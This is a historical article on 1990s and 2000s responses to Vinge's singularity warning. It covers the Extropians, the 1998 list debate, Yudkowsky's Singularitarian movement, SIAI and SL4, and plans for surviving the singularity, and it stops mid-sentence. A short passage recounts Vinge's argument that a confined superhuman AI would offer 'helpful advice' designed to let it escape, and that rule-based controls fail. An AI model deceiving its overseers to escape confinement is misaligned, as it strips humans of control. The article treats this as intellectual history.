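# Early Public and Activist Responses to Singularity Warnings: Communities, Survival Preparation and the Tone of 2000s Futurist Advocacy

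## What was the singularity warning, and who first took it up?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which people could no longer predict how the world would change. The best-known account of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote for a NASA symposium. He wrote it as a warning. He thought that the singularity was probably a few decades away, that nobody could stop it, and that humanity might not survive it. The Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle of technology enthusiasts centred in California, were among the first to discuss the warning at length, and they argued about it on their email list through the 1990s.

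Both the word and the mechanism predate Vinge's warning. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had spoken of history approaching "some essential singularity". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good called this the last invention people would need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge accepted the idea of an explosion but did not expect the machine to be docile, writing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

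### Vinge's argument

Vinge opened by claiming that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways this intelligence might arise. Researchers might build computers that were "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks and their users might wake up as a superhuman intelligence. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge projected that trend forward.

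Charles Platt, an acquaintance, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, the thirty years he forecast have passed and four years of that window remain. He never changed the dates much. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same schedule and still called the singularity the most likely outcome barring catastrophe.

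Vinge argued for a sudden break by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests designs on living animals, one generation at a time. People can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be as far above us as we are above the lower animals. They could also build their own successors, so each round would take less time than the one before. Vinge relied mostly on this analogy and offered no model of growth, an omission his critics on the Extropians' list later attacked.

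He described what would happen if the singularity never came. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines could not think, or single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In either case, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines that never became conscious.

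Vinge argued that if the singularity was possible, it would happen. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he reasoned, so a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He supported this large political claim with an appeal to incentives and a passing reference to the novel *Dune*, but did not look at any case in which states had tried to hold a technology back.

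Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom with molecule-sized machines), argued that people could confine a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers and still use its results. Vinge disagreed. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over years of thinking, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also made escape possible. Vinge argued that built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would fail too, because rules strict enough for safety would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

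The prisoner in the house is only a human who thinks fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought most speculation went no further. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from us as we differ from a dog, whose mind would produce no human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years.

Vinge saw physical extinction as one possible consequence of the singularity. Writers on the subject now use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Vinge did not think extinction was necessarily the scariest outcome. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing.

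Despite the paper's subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", Vinge offered a direction for research rather than practical instructions on what to store, where to live, what to learn or whom to join. He reasoned that people could not prevent the singularity but would be the ones to start it, and since even a large avalanche begins with something small, perhaps they could choose how it began.

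He had in mind intelligence amplification, which means using machines to make people smarter instead of building a separate mind. He thought this ought to be easier than designing a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, interfaces that did not tie the user to a desk, software that let groups think better than their members, links between nerves and silicon for artificial limbs, and experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop while wired to a computer.

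Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer, but he admitted that it had not. One of his informal reviewers observed that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one. Even in the best case, an immortal mind that never grew would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. One that did grow might have little sympathy for the person it had once been, and it is not obvious that this person would have survived. For readers who wanted to know what to do next, Vinge suggested working on user interfaces.

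### The Extropians

The Extropians had a magazine and an email list before Vinge gave his paper. They were part of a wider movement, transhumanism, which held that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and low intelligence. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the group to *Extropy*, a magazine founded in 1988 by Tom Morrow and Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California. They coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew some of the members, wrote a critical portrait of the group, *The Extropian Creed*, in which he put the first issue at 50 copies and dated the email list to 1991. The Extropy Institute followed in 1992. More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money started it.

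By the middle of the decade, the list mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom, who took part in it, remembered the economist Robin Hanson, Hal Finney, Anders Sandberg and Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko as some of the list's more thoughtful regulars. Goertzel named better-known figures behind the movement, including Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He also singled out a young member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts below human ability and rewrites its own code until it surpasses humans.

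The members' own FAQ conveys the mood. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, described uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a human mind to a computer, as modelling the brain neuron by neuron. They also recommended cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them, and called being frozen "the second-worst thing that can happen to you", after dying without being frozen.

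They also had a date. The commonest guess for the near edge of the singularity was about 2035, and the arithmetic behind it was simple:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing at up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second.
- For the price of one engineer an employer in 1998 could buy 100 personal computers, with about 2 × 10¹² bits a second between them. That is short by a factor of 50,000.
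- Computing power for a given price doubles about every two years. Sixteen doublings, or 32 years, multiply it by about 65,000 and close the gap.

Counted from 1998, this gives 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. The calculation covers only raw switching speed, not who would write the software. Chislenko, for one, noticed this gap and objected that applying a million times more computing power to a model of an insect yields a lot of very fast insects.

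Most Extropians were libertarians, some of them radical. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer*, reported that they wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Whether libertarianism was part of extropianism itself was a sore point. Bostrom had told the list that extropianism was transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, and More objected that the founding principles had never included any such doctrine. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, withdrew the description but asked whether someone could be an Extropian while believing that only a worldwide dictatorship could prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth.

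The first organised audience for Vinge's warning about the end of the human era was the Extropians, a group committed to optimism and distrustful of governments. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) opposed authoritarian control and rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts". He also made "practical optimism" a principle, and said that living well required "dismissing gloom, defeatism, and negativism". The Extropians would have readily accepted Vinge's claim that no law could hold the technology back, but his fears were harder to reconcile with their principles.

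### The September 1998 debate

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson tried to get the Extropians' list to examine the idea properly. He complained that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test anything. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky and Drexler, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join the discussion on the list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

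The sharpest disagreement was over Vinge's metaphor of "an opaque wall across the future". He had also compared humans facing their successors to goldfish facing humans. If he was right, there was little point in discussing what came after the singularity. Chislenko (1998), announcing the published debate that November, passed on a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

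Hanson thought the metaphor was harmful because it stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for trying. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot handle abstractions at all, whereas humans can and already have a science of minds in general. Finney suggested that people might predict superhuman minds in the limited way a butterfly predicts humans. The butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it correctly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is enough for its purposes. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that would apply to any mind, however clever, such as the speed of light.

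Bostrom made the most fundamental objection. He separated three claims that Vinge ran together: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could know anything about what followed. Someone who believed the third claim would have no reason to steer the event toward a good result, since no present action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom thought people could foresee a good deal. Barring a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, and those values would shape the future. He could conceive of a machine that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to see why anyone would build one. Vinge's own paper is vulnerable to Bostrom's argument, because its avalanche passage assumes that some starting conditions are better than others.

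Yudkowsky took the opposite position. When asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question. He wrote that human civilisation would not survive and that his first loyalty was to the singularity, not to humanity. Yet he was sure that the singularity was good, because he predicted that superintelligent beings would be better at working out what goodness is, even though he had just said that such minds could not be modelled.

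Under this pressure, Vinge softened his claim. He kept his intuition about the wall but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it, and settled on saying that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied with that and turned to speed.

Yudkowsky had published an illustration in which computers of human ability take two years to double computer speed. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which computing power is infinite. Hanson replied that the number of hardware researchers had grown greatly without shortening the doubling time in proportion, and that engineers pick the easy improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get smarter. Yudkowsky conceded that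 the calculation was an introduction to positive feedback, not a realistic scenario. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people.

Hanson never got the precise claim he wanted to test. On 16 September Vinge wrote that he was essentially making two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible within years, and it would make progress harder to understand. He said he was leaving open what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans.

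Yudkowsky did not see why Vinge's definition mattered so much. He argued in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that the subject to discuss was "Earth's Singularity". He told the list he believed in it because he thought that, with hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. By September 2000 he had his own email list, and discussions there had led to the founding of the Singularity Institute.

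## How did a mailing-list discussion become an activist movement?

Some Extropians lost patience with the argument over definitions. In September 1998, while Hanson was still pressing Vinge to say what he meant, a member who posted as den Otter wrote that people should start preparing for the singularity at once, by watching the technologies that might bring it about and getting rich "by any effective means" to set up a research facility for superintelligence. Mitchell Porter, another member, replied by opening an email list, superint, to discuss what superintelligence was and how people might achieve it. On 8 September, in *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) welcomed superint and recommended another new list, transtopia, for practical ways to prepare for the singularity and survive it.

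Starting a mailing list took minutes, and Porter had made one on the website of OneList, a hosting service. He did not have to leave the Extropians to do it, and the last post from the debate preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) is his, dated 20 September.

### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky's list came seven months later, and he was much pickier about who could join. On 5 April 1999, he told the Extropians in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he was gathering people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, so that they could share advice and resources.

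In the announcement, Yudkowsky gave the opening date as 11 April 1999 and asked people not to post before then, but in the charter pasted below it he wrote "Sunday, March 11th". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has the March date. "March" is almost certainly a slip, because 11 April 1999 was a Sunday and 11 March was a Thursday.

Yudkowsky admired the Extropians' list, which at its height was "a group of extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But members repeatedly complained that they did not talk enough about what to do now, that nobody in the discussions had the resources to act, and that too many posts were poor.

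Yudkowsky therefore sought people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and said openly that his standards would follow supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and little money, so he would admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested, but an applicant who brought only enthusiasm had to show intelligence, good manners and practical sense. He also hoped for AI researchers and science-fiction authors. Strangers could apply by sending their intended first post or a reason why he should be begging them to join. He feared a crowd of "enthusiastic idiots" who would argue ideology with every post until the serious people left.

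Most posts were to be announcements. Members could discuss something at length only if it was an actual project or business proposal, and they were to treat each other's posts as semi-confidential. Yudkowsky excluded four subjects:

- whether a future is desirable in principle
- techniques of personal improvement
- philosophy, ethics and morality, except for a brief mention of a principle when objecting to a specific proposal or suggesting ideas worth popularising
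- any question that did not reflect an immediate choice in reaching an achievable goal

These had been the staples of the Extropians' list, and he sent anyone who wanted to discuss them back there. In practice he loosened the ban by calling the topic list only a suggestion for members who had proved themselves, and by allowing argument on any singularity topic too sensitive for the public. Still, a member who began to doubt that the singularity was a good thing would normally have had to discuss that doubt elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any tycoons joined, partly because of the confidentiality rule.

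### Who counted as a Singularitarian

The Extropian Mark Plus introduced the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believed in the idea of a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He published the first version on 1 January 2000 and was still revising it in April 2001. The later text mentions the Singularity Institute, which did not exist when the first version came out, so it is not purely a record of his views at the start of 2000.

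In an early draft he had tried to make every principle a strict test that would apply even to an AI. Most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions, named Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism.

The term "Singularity" was broad enough to include almost everyone. A Singularitarian might expect rapid economic growth that ended poverty, a planet turned into computers with every human uploaded into a private paradise, or something no human could predict. Yudkowsky thought people with these different expectations should still divide their efforts in about the same way. But he wrote that in practice the dream of the Singularity shaped the people who held it, and he wanted it to.

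Activism was the main difference between the movement and the mailing-list discussion. Yudkowsky graded it at 25% for helping when a chance came along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that many Singularitarians were waiting for something to do, and he counted them as long as they were willing to act. He excluded people who thought the singularity was likely but did nothing about it, probably including many of the Extropians who had debated Vinge.

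Under Ultratechnology, the singularity had to be a natural event that people would bring about with machines. Yudkowsky explained that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. A new personal philosophy did not count either, because greater-than-human intelligence needed better hardware. Someone who believed the singularity would trigger Armageddon could be a Singularitarian if they kept that belief out of the engineering and preferably out of the conversation. Yudkowsky wanted anyone who sought Armageddon for its own sake to use the name "Armageddonist". He was strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" once the movement went public.

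Globalism excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity. Someone who thought that the first person to upload would win everything, and who meant to be that person, was a "posthumanist". Yudkowsky did not require altruism. Singularitarians could seek godhood for themselves if they believed it was open to everyone else. They could believe that the first group to build an AI would control the universe if they were willing to let another Singularitarian build it. They could even believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too. Yudkowsky's reason for the rule was that people who hijacked the idea for themselves would be "correctly called Nazis".

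Yudkowsky added five descriptive principles, which expressed common opinions but did not determine who belonged. One of them, Independence, is a theory of how a movement could work without leaders. Under this principle, if Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan and Bob hires Carol to write an AI, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is pursuing a personal goal and using the others to reach it. If every other Singularitarian died in "a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on. Yudkowsky warned that Independence might reflect his own philosophy more than other people's, and that he did not yet know how well it would work.

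He gave his own motive in the principle of Apotheosis. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wrote that he could face this, along with child abuse, torture and poverty, because he was working to stop all of it permanently. He wrote, "All you have to do is try to help save the world." He was anxious to keep religion out of the movement, yet he made it a very large promise, though he insisted that it could never be more than a hope.

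Gordon Worley, a member who had come from the Extropians, edited the introduction for newcomers. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, he repeated that a person could expect the singularity without being a Singularitarian. He began with the argument from ever-faster doublings of computer speed, although Yudkowsky had already conceded to Hanson that this was not a realistic scenario. Worley did add, however, that matters were "not quite so simple", and referred readers to the 1998 debate for perspective.

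The FAQ was meant to recruit a small number of people. Worley wrote that Singularitarians wanted to find people who could help, not to spread their ideas to everyone, and he hoped that some reader would go on to write part of the seed AI. He asked frightened readers to develop safe versions of the technology rather than block the work.

### The Institute and SL4

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had called for a nonprofit of this kind. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's official purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant designed to stay benevolent toward people. By September, Yudkowsky had declared much of his plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team could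 write the seed AI. A movement with that aim needed a few very good programmers and enough donors to pay them, and had little use for a mass membership.

It also needed a place for discussion, and Yudkowsky had already started another mailing list, SL4. The first email went out on 6 February 2000, nearly six months before the Institute existed. In an early thread that grew out of a 12 March 2000 message about a *Washington Post* article, the chief executive of a small software company praised a telephone service that he thought was as competent as a high-school intern.

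SL4 stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a 0-to-4 scale Yudkowsky had devised to measure how strange a future technology a person can accept calmly. In October 2000 he explained that people at level 2 should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them. The mailing list had this name because its members wanted to discuss the most shocking ideas, above all the singularity, without first having to calm anyone down.

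Yudkowsky meant the scale to measure what no longer shocked a person, but he noticed that nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, told readers in its notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that they could find their own level by checking that lower ones seemed boring and higher ones "flaky". But an idea can seem flaky because it is alarming or because the case for it is weak, so people who sort an audience by shock level can easily mistake a sceptic for someone who is merely frightened. Years later, in a discussion of *Shock levels are point estimates*, a former Singularitarian made the related point that being comfortable with an idea is different from believing it.

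Yudkowsky moderated SL4 the way he had planned to run the earlier list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the list's first live chat, to be held on 9 February 2002. He described SL4 as "a 'topic focus' list rather than a 'free speech' list", whose members preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. The Extropy Institute lent its server for the chat, so relations with the parent community were evidently still good.

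### What one member remembered

Worley told the story again some twenty years later in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. He thinks he found the Extropians through Slashdot, a technology news site, and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". He followed Yudkowsky to SL4, where the big question was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky eventually convinced him it would be dangerous. The chat channel brought people closer together and took up a lot of their time. Many members came to believe that AI was a threat and that they were "all too stupid to help". Yudkowsky stopped coming, the channel "went out with a whimper", and the community went quiet until Overcoming Bias began.

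Worley's account is good evidence of how it felt to be there, but weaker evidence of what happened and when. He admits that he is not sure who was on the list, so the famous names he gives (Drexler, Finney, Hanson and others) are not a reliable record of its members. He does not mention the Singularitarian list of 1999. He recalls SL4 dying down after a couple of years, yet the Institute was still sending its news there in 2004, and other members posted for years after that. He may also have attributed Yudkowsky's later views to the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky was still changing his mind about the danger.

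Worley says his attempts at Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, frustrated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to it. Yudkowsky did publish such a guide in 2003, but the only evidence that Worley prompted it is Worley's own memory.

### How many people were there?

Subscriber counts for these lists are hard to find, and even the parent list's record is incomplete. Harvey Newstrom, an Extropian, told Yudkowsky in June 1999 that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of a great library. The surviving archives, which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes available online, hold about 256,000 messages, but these span decades, and a few dozen prolific people could have written much of the material.

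The Institute's money is easier to count. Its executive director, Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, listed every donor for March and April 2004. There were nine:

| Type of gift | Donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Major contributions | 2 | $8,200, of which $7,000 came from one person |
| One-time contributions | 2 | $400 |
| Monthly contributions | 5 | $280 a month in total |

If all five monthly donors gave in both months, the total was $9,160. Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name and invited others to a planning meeting in a chat room every Sunday evening. He was looking for large donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts toward a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, and had one pledge of $2,000. The team to build the first general AI had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson had good reason to make the Institute look active, so he probably didn't leave out many supporters.

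Soon afterwards, in the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000, ten times Emerson's target. Thiel was the kind of supporter Yudkowsky had hoped to attract in 1999. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* reports 4,488 distinct donors since 2000, but that total includes many later years and is a poor guide to the number of early donors.

Smaller groups left fewer records. In *Singularity Action Group*, Sellar (2003) describes coming across the website of a group of that name while browsing. He found its members "slightly unhinged" but interesting, and wondered how they felt about problems that were already pressing, such as global warming and poverty. His blog post is evidence that the group had a website in October 2003 and that a stranger could find it, but it doesn't indicate how many members the group had.

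### From SL4 to LessWrong

The move away from SL4 began with a shortage of suitable people. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract them. This fits Worley's recollection that members had decided their problem was bad thinking more than a lack of intelligence. Teaching people to reason became part of the work on AI.

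Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney and Sandberg among the blog's early contributors, many of whom were familiar from the Extropians of the 1990s. In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog to debate how suddenly AI would overtake people, a question they had already argued about ten years before. Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a community site, in February 2009, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its initial content.

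Wei Dai, a regular on several of the mailing lists, later moved to LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts by Dai to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and to LessWrong from 2009. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai told members of another list, devoted to the theory that all possible universes exist, that LessWrong now took up most of Dai's online discussion time. By 2011 LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4, and a subscriber proposed closing SL4 permanently.

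When LessWrong opened, its rules barred discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, so newcomers did not at first find a singularity movement there.

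## What did "surviving the singularity" mean?

In August 1999 Clint O'Dell, a newcomer to the Extropians' list, asked what people meant by surviving the singularity, which he heard a lot about. Eugene Leitl replied that the times might become too interesting "for monkeys to survive", and that the way into the singularity led through great turmoil. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought that, given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, the whole thing would be over before anyone had time to panic, "or at least that's the idea".

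Neither of them told O'Dell who was supposed to survive. Vinge, despite his subtitle, had left that open too. Some list members meant their own survival, while others meant keeping enough people alive somewhere for the species to continue, or reaching a future that would be good for everyone. The differences mattered in practice because someone who wants to live through the event may try to delay it, while someone who fears for the species may want to hurry it. Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued from those two positions, on and off, for about eighteen months.

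### Staying alive oneself

In September 1998 den Otter proposed a "Singularity Club" for people who wanted to be present when superintelligence was created. Members would pool their money and talent, move to space to avoid a world war, and work on enhancing human beings while watching one another closely. When the technology was ready, they would all upload their minds at the same moment. He wrote that anything could happen after that.

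Yudkowsky asked whether den Otter was sure he was one of the Chosen. Den Otter answered that he had chosen himself, and that anyone could join "this group of survivalists" by doing the same. He said he had told hundreds of people about it on the web and almost nobody had listened. He expected to fail and die but thought he had nothing to lose by trying, which was also his reason for signing up to be frozen. He saw the likely members' lack of money as the group's great weakness. "Money=power, money=life", he wrote. The following March he argued that getting rich might be the most useful thing a transhumanist organisation could do, since the first uploads would be expensive.

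Yudkowsky thought the plan was "too damn slow". Enhancing a human brain would take at least a decade, probably starting in infancy, and he did not expect the world to last that long. He trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. He also argued that the first enhanced humans would build an AI anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Den Otter replied that people should ask what was safer, not what was easier, and asked whether Yudkowsky trusted an AI more than he trusted himself.

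By March 1999 den Otter had hardened his position. The list used the word "Power" for a superintelligent being, and he now held that any Power "which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a machine or a human. He concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he himself could transcend. Michael Lorrey, another member, pointed out that somebody has to go first. He suggested interviewing the candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office, since he saw being a god as a kind of office. Den Otter objected that lie detectors would catch only bad liars, and that even a sincere altruist might become genocidal once he was more than human.

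That objection also weakens den Otter's own plan, because if an uploaded altruist's wishes are unpredictable, so are his. Yudkowsky made this point to him in January 2000, arguing that a change that could destroy a person's concern for others could also destroy his concern for himself, and he might then overwrite himself with something more efficient. Den Otter granted the possibility but wanted to make that decision himself. Much of his case rests on this wish for control, which a calculation of survival odds doesn't capture well.

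### A colony on Mars

Den Otter needed somewhere to wait while the technology matured. On 25 March 1999 he suggested a settlement on Mars that could keep people alive for ten years or more, reached with a scaled-up version of the engineer Robert Zubrin's Mars Direct plan. Yudkowsky put the chance of this at effectively zero and asked why anyone should help den Otter build a Mars colony if only den Otter was going to transcend.

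Billy Brown (1999), in *Space Colony Survival*, gave the most detailed objection. He agreed that a colony would be good insurance against "grey goo", meaning runaway molecular machines that consume everything they touch. But he thought any colony people could actually build would depend on supplies from Earth and die within a few years of losing them. He argued in four steps:

1. Nobody can live anywhere else in the solar system without elaborate machinery, so a colony that can't maintain its machinery soon dies.
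2. The colony should be able to produce its own singularity if Earth is lost. That requires tens of thousands of the best minds on Earth, or a few hundred thousand ordinary researchers, to keep most scientific knowledge in use.
3. The researchers need an economy to support them. A bare minimum would take several hundred thousand people, and a versatile economy would take millions of first-rate people or tens of millions of average ones.
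4. A massive worldwide effort in 1999 might land a few hundred people on Mars. If launch costs fell dramatically over twenty years it might land a few thousand. That is too few people by a factor of at least 100, and too little equipment by a factor of at least 10,000.

Only vastly greater wealth, nanotechnology or human-level AI could close the gap, and Brown thought either technology would make the colony pointless.

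Den Otter replied that he wanted only to survive and did not need a blooming civilisation. He said a few hundred specialists could grow vegetables in greenhouses, farm insects for meat and improvise repairs, as the crew of the Mir space station had done. If Earth had a grey goo problem, nanotechnology must already work, and the colonists could take it with them. If all this failed, the last survivors could load their frozen colleagues into a ship and aim it at the region of space most likely to contain intelligent life.

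Brown objected that a colony that has to last can't live off a stock of spare parts, so it must be able to make its equipment, the tools that make the equipment, and the tools that make those tools. He put the cost of delivery to Mars at tens of thousands of dollars a pound, or about a million dollars to land each person with a pressure suit and a few necessities. Life support would add tons per person, and nobody had yet come close to building a fully closed system. Den Otter answered that a colony could take oxygen and water from Mars and needn't be fully closed, but for the sake of argument he raised the colony's population to between 100,000 and 200,000.

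Brown had the better of the engineering, though his claim that nanotechnology would make a colony pointless was too neat. He himself allowed that colonies would become feasible if nanotechnology turned out to be moderately advanced and AI turned out to be very hard. In that case everything depends on whether the colonists can leave before the war starts. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, guessed how long each development would take, counting from the arrival of nanotechnology:

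| Development | Time after nanotechnology arrives |
|---|---|
| Military "attack goo" | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Defences against ordinary grey goo | 1 year |
| A working lunar colony | 2 years |
| Uploading | 4 years |

By these guesses, the weapons would arrive 21 months before the first colony. Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't see where the lunar colonies would come from". He expected the United States government to seize the technology, then either conquer the world or keep the technology secret. If the secret leaked, he thought someone might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

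By November 1999, all three men were interested in planning a space settlement in advance. Yudkowsky asked whether any work done now could speed up a self-sustaining settlement in Earth orbit once nanotechnology arrived. Brown, who had been gloomy in March, thought that about 75% of the lead time and 10% of the spending could come before the breakthrough. Den Otter wanted to make the settlement, now for 100 to 1,000 people, part of an "Ascension Initiative" that would also run nuclear shelters with their own cryonics facility. He admitted that space would help against nanotechnology but not much against AI, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted back to him in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000).

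People outside these lists also hoped for a refuge in space and set deadlines for it. The Space Review's *Diversifying our planetary portfolio* quotes a claim from a July 2007 *New York Times* article that humanity needed a working Mars colony within 46 years.

### Keeping the species alive

Lorrey wanted a colony to provide "a fallback population" if grey goo destroyed life on Earth. This aim differs from den Otter's, even if the spaceship is the same, because it could be met no matter who went.

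Yudkowsky took the same view in *The Plan to Singularity*. He had dismissed den Otter's Mars colony, but he included a section on "survival stations", which would most likely be in space. A station had to exist before military nanotechnology did, be out of the line of fire, sustain life indefinitely, and let a small population grow into a reasonably large culture. He wrote that the human species was the first priority and that the survival of individuals, "including ourselves", had to come second. This applied to dividing a project's resources, and he did not expect the two aims to conflict directly. As a first step, he imagined paying for a paper on what a station would require.

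He also had plans in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. He thought the best was to design a crude seed AI in advance and run it on the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, so that speed would make up for its stupidity. If the mere prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he expected humanity to survive, perhaps in Australia, but to be set back ten to fifty years. He therefore suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative" to preserve knowledge of AI and computing, and a time capsule built to last a thousand years.

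These plans show that he cared about the survival of the species because he thought that as long as anyone was left, someone would eventually write an AI. In April 1999 he told the list that there were only two realistic stable states, a singularity or a planet on which every human was dead. In the Plan he defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, and counted widespread war with billions of deaths as probably "at least a partial failure". Even after such a war, a survivor in orbit could still bring about the singularity, which was the outcome he was trying to protect.

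### A future that is good for everyone

Yudkowsky wanted much more than a few survivors in orbit. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he described the best outcome as endless growth in mind and strength of personality for every human being. He accepted that this might never happen, since superintelligences with no particular reason to be fond of humanity might break everyone up into "spare atoms".

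In January 2000, den Otter told Yudkowsky that a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence did not mean a 50% chance of paradise, which he put at 25%. A survivor might be a "cowering creature" living on handouts, or might be stranded forever in a backwater simulation. This distinction matters for almost every percentage in the debate, because the two men rarely said whether they were estimating the chance of staying alive or the chance of a life worth having.

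Yudkowsky was casual about the difference because he thought there was effectively no chance that some humans would transcend with their selves intact while the rest died. A person whose self had survived, he reasoned, would not kill everyone else. "We're all in this together", he wrote in March 1999. A year later he told den Otter that he was not asking him to give up his selfishness, only to see that the right action was the same with or without it.

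### The argument for speed

That action was to build an AI as soon as possible. In October 1999 another list member, Xiaoguang Li, summarised the argument, and Yudkowsky replied, "So far, so good." Put together with what he had told den Otter in March, it runs like this:

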